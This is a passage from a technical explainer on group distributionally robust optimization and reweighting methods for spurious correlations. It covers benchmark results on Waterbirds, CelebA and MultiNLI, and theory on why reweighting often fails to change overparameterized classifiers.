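2. Multiply each group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1.
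3. Hold the weights fixed and take a gradient step on the weighted loss: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g(\theta)$.

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2 and 0.5, one update with $\eta=0.1$ raises the higher-loss group's weight from 50% to about 54%. If the losses stay the same, ten updates raise it to 82%. The KL weights in the section on reweighting depended only on the current losses, but here each update builds on the previous weights, so one group's weight keeps growing relative to another's for as long as its loss is higher.

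Training takes less than 5% longer than ERM for the same number of passes through the data. When the loss is convex in the parameters, the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

For convex losses, training with some set of group weights, fixed throughout training, leads to the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with one parameter and two data points in which every fixed weighting selects a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0, while DRO finds a compromise with a worst-case loss of 0.6.

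### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

In each of the three tests, an attribute predicts the label in most of the training data but has no bearing on the right answer. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. Each combination of label and attribute forms a group.

Waterbirds is a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and about 95% of the birds appear on their usual background. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A model that used only the background would classify about 95% of the images correctly but get all 56 of these wrong.

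The CelebA task is to say whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

In MultiNLI (MNLI in the previous section), the model judges whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "never" or "nobody". Contradictions make up 76% of the training pairs with a negation and 30% of those without one. The smallest of the six groups, in which the second sentence is implied and contains a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs.

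The measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard pretrained networks in three ways. The first was training to convergence, when the model fits nearly every training example. The second added a penalty on large parameters, at 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. The third was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data.

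| Test | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | To convergence | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | To convergence | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

At convergence, group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds but almost nothing on MultiNLI and nothing on CelebA. Both methods had fit at least 99% of the training examples in every group, which left the adversary hardly any loss to reweight (the next section explains the theory). The CelebA models misclassified most new images from the worst group, even though they had fit nearly all of its training images.

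A model whose training stops early can't fit every example, so fitting one group better means fitting others worse. On CelebA, the early-stopped ERM model correctly classified only 14.2% of the worst group's training images, while the group DRO model correctly classified 85.1%. Group DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's across the three datasets.

The gap between 86.0% and 6.7% on Waterbirds overstates group DRO's advantage, because stopping early made ERM far worse than it was at convergence. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping point separately for each method, group DRO still did much better than ERM, scoring 91.4% against 63.7% on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 47.8% on CelebA and 77.7% against 66.4% on MultiNLI.

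Models also overfit small groups more. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, a group of 56 images gets an extra 0.27 and the largest group, with 3,498, gets 0.03. Group DRO then keeps giving the small group extra weight even after its training loss matches the other groups'. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At $C=4$, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

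### Balancing the data

Much of this improvement doesn't require an adversary. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often instead, they got 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but 64.8% on MultiNLI, slightly worse than ERM.

Idrissi and colleagues tested an even cruder method, which deletes examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the data. The researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each one five times. Deletion scored 89.1% on Waterbirds and group DRO scored 87.1%, a gap smaller than the variation between group DRO's runs. On average, a pass through the data took 5 minutes after deletion and 39 minutes with group DRO.

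ERM also did much better in their experiments, with 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. This suggests that part of group DRO's original advantage came from weak settings for ERM.

MultiNLI was the exception, with group DRO scoring 78.0% and the best balancing method 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude for this test. Only about 7% of the pairs contain a negation, so the misleading clue helps with few cases and the model has to learn other features anyway. Deleting 96% of the data to remove a mild correlation does more harm than good, whereas group DRO can limit its reweighting to what the losses require.

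### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier combines the features extracted by the rest of the network into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, traced most of the failure to this layer. A network they trained on Waterbirds with ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain gray. For another network, trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds, the same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognize the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

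The remedy is to replace only the last layer of the trained network, fitting the new one on a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group. The new layer is an ordinary logistic regression on the network's features. Once the network has computed those features, fitting the layer takes minutes, even on a dataset of 1.2 million images.

Retraining the last layer can't restore information lost in earlier layers. In one synthetic test, a handwritten digit in the top half of each image predicted the label perfectly during training, but the correct label depended on whether the bottom half showed a car or a truck. The last layer's inputs no longer held enough information to identify the vehicle reliably. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) instead fitted the new classifier on features selected from all the layers,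 which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

If the retraining set is unbalanced, the developer has to choose between deleting examples and weighting them. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for the rarer of two classes in an idealized model with bell-shaped features and a squared loss. Let $\pi$ be the rare class's share of the data, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. The weight that minimizes the error on the worse class is

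$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

The first term is the usual weight, which makes both classes count equally. It equals 4 for a class with a 20% share. With five examples per feature ($\delta=0.2$), the second term adds 3, so the best weight is 7. When $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, no weight can equalize the two errors.

In this model, weighting examples works better than deleting them, because deletion leaves fewer examples per feature. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying deletion first, but they were training whole networks, which can fit every example whatever its weight. Stromberg and colleagues' results are for classes, though their equations also allow weights on groups.

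### Ensembles of prototypes

A single last layer draws one boundary, which may suit the large groups better than the small ones. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces that layer with 15 small classifiers. Each one stores a learned point, or prototype, for every class and gives the highest score to the class whose prototype is closest to the new example. Each classifier is trained on a different random subset of held-out data, with a penalty for similar prototypes of the same class, so that the classifiers tend to rely on different features. The final prediction is the average of their predictions.

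Here are the worst-group accuracies, with group labels available for training or retraining in every row except ERM:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, tuned by Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Deleting examples to balance groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO, original tests | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO, rerun by Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
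| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Prototype ensemble | 94.1% | 90.3% | 75.3% |

The two runs of group DRO on Waterbirds differ by 4.3 points, which is more than the spread among the top three results on that test, so their ranking is uncertain. Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI is more reliable because it appears in both runs.

Longer training and, for images, more varied training pictures also contributed to the ensemble's scores. Without them, it scored 91.0% on Waterbirds and 87.7% on CelebA. The group DRO figures that To and colleagues use for comparison match the original ones, so group DRO didn't have these advantages. Increasing the number of prototypes per class from one to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by a relative average of only 3.7% on four datasets, and using more than 15 added nothing.

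### When the rare groups are tiny

A hospital may have fewer than 56 images of a rare group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three newer methods on very small datasets. They used nine versions of five image tasks. In eight, the training set had 800 images and each rare group had only 8, plus 2 more for choosing settings. The ninth, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, had 93 training images in its rarest group.

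Worst-group accuracy averaged 22% across the nine versions before correction, 36% after last-layer retraining and 48% after group DRO. Group DRO did better than retraining in seven of the nine. On the follicles, where the rare group was larger, retraining raised the score from 48.1% to 70.8% and group DRO to 66.7%.

Delzer and Bender tested neither method under ideal conditions. They applied group DRO to models that had already finished ordinary training, so there was often little loss left to reweight. They also retrained the last layer on images that the model had already fit, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out images. The study therefore shows how well the two methods repair a biased model when very little data is available. They did not test Idrissi's balancing methods or To's prototype ensembles.

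Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the best average, 63%. This method alters each image until the model changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the correct answer has also changed, and if it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data. The new images add examples to the rare groups. In the experiments, the "expert" was another model trained on balanced data, so this method used information that was unavailable to the other methods.

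### When nobody has labeled the groups

Labeling every training example by group is expensive, and developers may not know which groups matter. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) instead used a chi-squared ball wide enough to contain every group above a chosen size. To cover any group that makes up 10% of the data, the adversary must be able to give the group's members a weight of 10 and everyone else 0, which requires a radius of $\tfrac12(0.1\times9^2+0.9\times1)=4.5$. A ball that wide also lets the adversary concentrate weight on mislabeled examples.

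Adversarially reweighted learning restricts the adversary by making it a second network that sets each example's weight based on the example's input and label, so similar examples tend to get similar weights. The adversary can raise the weight of a recognizable kind of case, but it has more trouble singling out scattered labeling errors.

Just Train Twice is simpler. It trains an ERM model for a short time and assumes that this model has learned only the easy, misleading clue, so its mistakes should come mostly from the rare groups. A second model then trains on the same data, in which each example the first model got wrong is repeated. Idrissi and colleagues tested the method with 4 to 100 repetitions on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of online comments. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1%, barely above ERM's 73.5%. Sampling the classes equally often, which needs no group labels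 either, gave 76.2%.

All these scores depended on group labels in another way. Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels there. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the results were much worse:

| Method | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% |
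| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Deleting examples to balance groups | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

ERM tuned with group labels beat group DRO tuned without them. These figures suggest that a developer who can label only a few hundred examples should use them for validation. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods for spurious correlations tune on group labels, and argue that anyone who has such labels should also use them to fit the model, as last-layer retraining does. To and colleagues report results for their ensemble without group labels, including 84.6% on CelebA, but they also say they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy.

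Tuning is also unreliable when the validation data contain only a few members of the rare group. Delzer and Bender had only two such images, so the group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model could reach 100% by luck. They also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heat maps of the pixels each prediction relied on, but this gave usable labels for only five of their nine dataset versions. In one failure, the clusters separated celebrity photographs by background color instead of the person's gender.

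### How the groups are drawn

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) show that the obvious way to choose groups, picking those the model performs poorly on, can make the model worse. They started from a real case in which a chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex and resampling the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model relied on chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in X-rays of men and women.

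They recreated this pattern in four datasets. In their X-ray version, the label is fluid around the lungs, the misleading attribute is a pacemaker, and the correlation holds for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. They trained models with different groupings and tested them on data without the correlation.

Groups that combined the label with the misleading attribute helped both group DRO and equal sampling, in some cases by more than 0.07 in the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Training with random groups, or with groups based on sex, sex and label together, the label alone or the pacemaker alone, tended to do worse than ERM, by up to 0.08.

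Reweighting a group cannot change the mix of cases inside it. The correlation holds for between 80% and 95% of the weighted data however the adversary weights the two sexes, so the pacemaker remains a useful clue. Grouping by label and pacemaker separates the patients who fit the correlation from those who don't, so weighting these groups equally reduces the share who fit it to 50%.

Alloula and colleagues measured this as the smallest KL divergence between the reweighted training data and the balanced test data. Weighting by sex could not reduce it below its original value of 0.527. Weighting by label and pacemaker reduced it to 0.113, and adding sex reduced it to 0. Across groupings, lower divergence correlated with better test performance, with correlation magnitudes between 0.73 and 0.97.

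The same explanation covers fairness between the sexes, or whichever attribute plays that role in the other datasets. These are averages for group DRO and equal sampling:

| Grouping used in training | Accuracy on the worse-served sex or equivalent | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex or equivalent | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Label and misleading attribute | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
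| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Randomly splitting useful groups into smaller ones made no significant difference, and errors in the group labels did harm only when they affected more than 10% of examples. A developer who suspects several attributes can therefore include them all, as long as each resulting group still has enough examples. Leaving out the attribute that causes the failure is a more serious mistake. Developers can't use the divergence to detect this mistake in practice, because computing the divergence requires knowing the test distribution, so Alloula and colleagues advise them to investigate why a model fails before choosing the groups.

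## Why reweighting can leave a classifier unchanged

Reweighting may fail to help because the groups are badly drawn. Two mathematical results give more basic reasons, and people often confuse them. The first concerns the objective. If only mistakes count and the adversary may reweight any example, the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error. This holds for models of any size, and the remedy is to restrict the adversary. The second concerns the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. A model large enough to fit every training example can end up at the same solution whatever the weights, even if the developer has chosen the ambiguity set well. The remedies are to stop training early, penalize large parameters or change the loss.

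### When only mistakes count

Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and a model errs on a fraction $p$ of examples. The CVaR adversary may give each example a weight of up to $1/\alpha$. The mistakes can therefore make up at most $p/\alpha$ of the total weight, and never more than all of it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\left(1,\;\frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, an average error of 5.8% becomes a worst-case error of 58%, and 7.5% becomes 75%. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) concludes that minimizing the average error already minimizes the worst-case error. The only complication is that models that err on a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the data all tie at a worst-case error of 100%, because the adversary can fill its whole subpopulation with mistakes.

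Hu and colleagues had already proved the same thing for f-divergence balls. All mistakes have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by giving them different weights. Averaging their weights leaves the error unchanged and cannot increase the divergence, because $f$ is convex. The same holds for the correct answers. The adversary therefore chooses only the total weight on mistakes, and the highest value it can reach depends only on $p$, not on which patients the model misclassifies.

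For the chi-squared divergence, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, write the worst-case error as

$$p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}\quad\text{for }p<\frac{1}{1+2\rho},$$

and 1 for any larger $p$. This is the earlier formula $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sigma$, since a loss that is 1 with probability $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It rises with $p$ until it reaches 1. A developer who tunes a model's settings by this worst-case error will choose the settings that plain validation error would have chosen, apart from ties.

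### Training on a smoother loss

Developers rarely train on the error rate because it changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They use a surrogate such as cross-entropy, which also depends on the model's confidence. A DRO adversary can then give confident mistakes more weight than mild ones, so the argument above no longer applies. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems for this case.

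One result describes an ideal learner that knows the true training distribution and may choose any function. It assumes that $f$ is differentiable and that the surrogate loss treats the classes symmetrically and is classification-calibrated, meaning that the ideal learner would reach the lowest possible error rate by minimizing the average loss. The logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses qualify. Under these assumptions, DRO predicts the same label as ERM, the most probable one under the training distribution, at every input where the adversary leaves any weight.

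Suppose that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have flu and 30% have a cold, but the robust classifier predicts "cold". With a calibrated loss, that can be the best prediction only if the adversary's weights have made colds the majority. But a classifier that predicts "cold" has a higher loss on the flu cases, so the adversary could increase the average loss by moving weight back to them, which would also bring the distribution closer to the original. The weights that made colds the majority therefore can't have been the worst ones. The adversary may push the two illnesses toward equal shares but has no reason to go further.

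The other theorem covers finite data and any model with a single numerical output, including deep networks. It shows, as noted earlier, that DRO amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss. If the original loss is convex and calibrated, the steeper loss is too, under a mild condition that the KL divergence always satisfies. So DRO, like ERM, aims for the best classifier for the training distribution.

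Despite this theorem, DRO and ERM do give different classifiers in practice. A model limited to straight boundaries may be unable to represent the ideal classifier, and two calibrated losses can then select different lines. But the theorem removes the reason to expect the DRO classifier to make fewer mistakes after a shift.

### Restricting the adversary

Which of two models is better can depend on the kind of adversary. In the hypothetical hospital, model A errs on 2% of adults and 40% of children. Suppose a new model D errs on 7% of adults and 12% of children. The mix is still 90% adults and 10% children.

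| What the adversary may do | Error of model A | Error of model D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average error) | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Reweight any patient, CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ | 58% | 75% |
| Reweight any patient, chi-squared radius 0.5 | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| Reweight only the two age groups, chi-squared radius 0.5 | 17.2% | 9.0% |
| Choose any mixture of the two age groups | 40% | 12% |

Model A does better whenever the adversary can reweight individual patients, because the adversary then upweights misdiagnosed patients in both age groups, and A misdiagnoses fewer patients overall. If the adversary must give all children the same weight, it has to upweight the correctly diagnosed children along with the misdiagnosed ones, and D does much better. The third and fourth rows use the same divergence and radius, and differ only in whether the adversary can single out patients. D has the lower error whenever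 children make up more than about 15% of patients.

Hu and colleagues propose this restriction as the remedy. For the chi-squared divergence and a moderate radius, the restricted worst-case error is the average error plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the group errors, with each group weighted by its size. That standard deviation is 11.4 points for model A and 1.5 for model D. Developers can use the formula to choose a radius, because it shows how much average accuracy they are trading for evenness.

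They compared the methods on eight datasets with linear models, a KL radius of 0.5, and either classes or finer categories as the groups, which made twelve comparisons. Reweighting whole groups had a lower worst-case error than ERM in eleven, when the test adversary could also reweight only groups. Unrestricted reweighting beat ERM in only two, and its average error was higher in all twelve. On a letter-recognition dataset, for instance, these were the results with classes as groups:

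| Training | Average error | Error under the worst reweighting of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| Reweighting any example | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Reweighting whole classes | 19.3% | 22.5% |

The success of group reweighting is unsurprising because the test used the same groups and radius as training. The failure of unrestricted reweighting is more informative. Hu and colleagues suspect the steeper loss made it too sensitive to outliers.

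Another way around the result is to randomize the classifier. For example, five models might each have 90% accuracy, with no two wrong on the same example. If we pick one of them at random for each prediction, the average error is still 10%, but no example has more than a 20% chance of being misclassified. The CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is therefore 20%, compared with 100% for any one of the models alone. Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomized classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error, and they build such mixtures using boosting, which trains a sequence of models on changing weights. In this example, though, a majority vote of the five models would always be right, so it would be a better way to use them than picking one at random.

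### How much data the worst case requires

Even when ERM already solves the worst-case problem for the error rate, guaranteeing a low worst-case error takes more data than guaranteeing an equally low ordinary error. At a chi-squared radius of 0.5, a worst-case error of 1% requires an ordinary error of about 0.01%, because the square root in the formula magnifies small errors. When a perfect classifier exists, the data needed for ordinary learning grow in inverse proportion to the target error, so guaranteeing a worst-case error of 1% takes roughly 100 times as much data as guaranteeing an ordinary error of 1%.

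Aigner-Horev and colleagues work out the requirement for the divergences whose $f$ grows like $t^k$, with $k_*=k/(k-1)$ as before. Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable gap between the model's worst-case error and the lowest that any classifier in the set can reach. If some classifier in the set makes no mistakes, the number of examples needed is of order

$$\max\left\{\frac1\varepsilon,\;\frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{k_*}}\right\}\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

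Here $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of failure and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every way. If no classifier is perfect, the two terms become $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $\rho^{1/(k-1)}/\varepsilon^{\max(k_*,2)}$. ERM achieves both rates up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formulas reduce to those for ordinary learning.

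For chi-squared without a perfect classifier, this is the usual rate for ordinary training, which Zhou and Liu's more general guarantee did not reach. It also holds for the simple sets of classifiers that Duchi and Namkoong's proof excluded. But "ERM" here means finding the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, which is often computationally infeasible. The theorem gives no guarantee for a network trained on cross-entropy.

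### Different routes to the same solution

A separate problem is that large networks can often fit every training example exactly. The weighted loss is then zero for any choice of weights. Many parameter settings achieve zero loss, so the result depends on which one the optimizer reaches.

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study all methods that take gradient steps on a weighted training loss, where the weight on each example may change from step to step. They call this family generalized reweighting. It includes ERM, fixed weights, group DRO and most other forms of worst-case reweighting.

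Take a linear model $\theta\cdot x$ with more parameters than examples, and suppose that no training input is a combination of the others. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta\cdot x-y)^2$ and step size $\eta$, each update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

Every step adds multiples of the training inputs to $\theta$, and the weights $q_i$ affect only those multiples. So after any number of steps, $\theta$ equals its starting value plus some combination $\sum_i c_i x_i$. Fitting the data exactly imposes $n$ equations on the $n$ coefficients $c_i$, and these equations have exactly one solution. Any reweighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore reaches the same $\theta$ as ERM from the same start.

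Two examples are enough to show this. Let the inputs be perpendicular and of length 1, with targets of 1, and start from $\theta=0$ with a step size of 1. The gap between an output and its target then shrinks by a factor of $1-q_i$ at each step. One run gives the favored example a weight of 0.9 and the other a weight of 0.1. Another run gives both 0.5. The table shows how far each output has come toward its target:

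| Steps | Weight 0.9 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 27% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.997% | 100% |

After ten steps, the neglected example has reached 65% of its target, compared with 99.9% under equal weights. Yet both runs converge to $\theta=x_1+x_2$, so in the limit they make the same prediction for every input. The weights affect only how fast the model learns each example.

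The argument holds only if the training loss reaches zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does if the step size is small and every weight converges to a positive value. A permanent weight of zero removes an example and its direction from training. Without the second example, training would end at $\theta=x_1$, and the model would predict 0 for $x_2$. So deleting examples to balance groups can change a model that fits all the training data, even when giving those examples small positive weights would not.

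Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They used ERM, fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and group DRO. All three methods reduced the training loss to zero and converged to the same parameters. The experiment is too small to prove much by itself, but it confirms that group DRO's changing weights settle down, as the theorem requires.

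### Wide networks and weak penalties

A very wide network can fit the data with very small changes to its parameters, so it behaves almost like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output at the start of training. The span argument then applies approximately. Zhai and colleagues prove that, at any test input of length at most 1, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted and ERM networks shrinks to zero as the width grows.

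The strict conditions require a fully connected network with smooth units, a particular random initialization and a squared loss. The gradient features of the training examples must also be linearly independent, the step size must be small, the example weights must converge to positive values, and training must continue indefinitely. CVaR doesn't clearly meet these conditions, since it gives zero weight to most examples at any moment. For a linear model, the span argument still covers CVaR if the training loss reaches zero.

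An L2 penalty, which charges the model for moving its parameters away from their starting values, makes the solution depend on the weights. In the two-example case with a penalty of strength $\mu$, each output ends at

$$\frac{q_i}{q_i+\mu}.$$

With $\mu=0.1$, the uneven weights give outputs of 0.9 and 0.5, while equal weights give 0.83 for both. With $\mu=0.001$, the outputs are 0.999 and 0.990, against 0.998 for equal weights, so the weights make almost no difference. A similar general theorem holds for wide networks. If the penalized model's training loss ends below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most $O(\sqrt\epsilon)$. A penalty that lets the model fit its training data nearly perfectly is too weak to help, which is consistent with group DRO needing very strong penalties.

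There is also evidence from networks that meet none of the strict conditions. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019), training convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs with relative class weights from 1:128 to 128:1. Early in training, networks that gave dogs more weight labeled more test images as dogs. By about the 230th pass through the data, all the networks labeled about half the images as dogs, which was the correct share. An L2 penalty partly restored the effect of the weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

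Vo also used points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The example weights still affected a linear classifier's boundary after 10,000 passes, because a linear classifier can't separate the crescents and has to misclassify some points. A small network could separate them, so its final predictions did not depend on the weights.

### Why stopping early helps

In the two-example table, the model has learned the favored example almost completely after three steps and the other hardly at all. If the favored example stands for a neglected group, the weights help most at this point, and further training undoes their effect. This fits group DRO's results on CelebA, where it gained nothing over ERM at convergence but a great deal with early stopping.

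Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, calculate how the timing depends on the imbalance. Their simplified network has two layers and freely adjustable features, and it trains on a squared loss. Half of the classes are common and half are rare, with $R$ times as many examples in each common class. The model has to learn to tell the common classes apart, the common from the rare, and the rare classes from each other. Ordinary training learns these distinctions one after another, in that order, because each takes a time inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the labels. Measured relative to the time of the earliest distinction, the delay before the last one is

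$$\sqrt R-1\ \text{ for ERM},\qquad \sqrt2\,\frac{\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt R+1}-1\ \text{ with reweighting}.$$

The weights here are inversely proportional to the square root of each class's frequency. At $R=10$, the delay is 2.16 for ERM and 0.13 with reweighting. At $R=100$, it is 9 for ERM and 0.29 with reweighting. The delay with reweighting never exceeds 0.41. ERM and reweighting end with the same outputs on the training data.

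Zhao and Thrampoulidis found a similar pattern in a real network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Under ordinary training, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the common from the rare by step 150, but it separated the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it improved on all four digits together and had largely learned them by step 70. In this experiment, reweighting would have helped a lot if training had stopped at step 100, but probably very little if it had stopped at step 1,000.

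The calculation describes how a model learns its training examples and does not predict accuracy on new examples. It also gives no rule for when to stop training.

### Losses that keep the effect of the weights

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that reweighting can leave a classifier unchanged because of the loss, not the size of the model.

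For a label $y$ of 1 or −1, the margin $m=y\,\theta\cdot x$ is positive when the model is right. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, never reaches zero, so on separable data the parameters keep growing and only their direction converges, to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the closest training example. Weights don't change this classifier, because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point don't change which points are closest to the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan proved this for fixed weights, and Zhai and colleagues extended it to changing weights that stay above some positive level, provided the training loss approaches zero and the direction converges.

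Reweighting can leave a classifier unchanged because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. For a large margin $m$, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by 9 gives about $e^{-(m-2.2)}$. A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 2.2 from the margin, which is negligible once margins reach the hundreds. If the loss were $1/m$, multiplying it by 9 would give $1/(m/9)$, which is the same as dividing the margin by 9 and matters as much at large margins as at small ones.

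Wang and colleagues accordingly use a loss that behaves like $1/m^\alpha$ for large margins, where $\alpha$ is now a positive exponent chosen by the developer. For linear models, gradient descent then converges to the direction that minimizes

$$\sum_i\frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^\alpha}\quad\text{with }\|\theta\|=1,$$

which plainly depends on the weights $w_i$. In the two-example case with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\alpha=1$, the margins end in the ratio $9^{1/3}\approx2.1$, whereas the logistic loss makes them equal.

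Suppose one class has $\tau$ times as many examples as the other. In very high dimensions, the examples are nearly perpendicular, so each rare example must contribute about $\tau$ times as much to $\theta$ as each common one for the classes to balance. Because an example's contribution grows as the cube root of its weight, each rare example needs a weight of about $\tau^3$. With ten times as many cats as dogs, each dog needs a weight of about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. Wang and colleagues prove that weights of this order bring the test error to zero in a model with two well-separated clusters, under conditions in which the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least an eighth of a balanced test set.

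They also trained neural networks to fit every training image. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other used a 2% sample of CelebA in which the smallest group had 33 images. With the new loss, the weights affected the classifier, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with reweighted cross-entropy. Raising the weights to a power helped further, although training became unstable well before the exponent reached 3. Early stopping improved results with both losses and, on CelebA, left little difference between them. A developer who already stops early may therefore gain less from the new loss.

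Changing the targets also works. In the two-example case, raising the second target from 1 to 2 moves the endpoint to $x_1+2x_2$, however the steps are weighted. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, analyze this for a rare and a common group that differ in a misleading feature. They simulated 200 training examples, 10 of them from the rare group. Raising the rare group's targets lowered the worst-group error until those targets were 19 times the common group's, the same as the ratio of the group sizes. Beyond that, the common group had the higher error.

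### Where the theory stops

Zhai and colleagues accept that their result can fail for other losses, and they list those losses among the remedies. Their theorems also don't cover the most common case, a neural network trained on a classification loss without a penalty, because the parameters then grow forever and a linear model no longer approximates the network well. They can show that a network trained with a penalty agrees with a maximum-margin classifier on test inputs far enough from that classifier's boundary. The required distance shrinks slowly, by less than a third when the training loss falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$.

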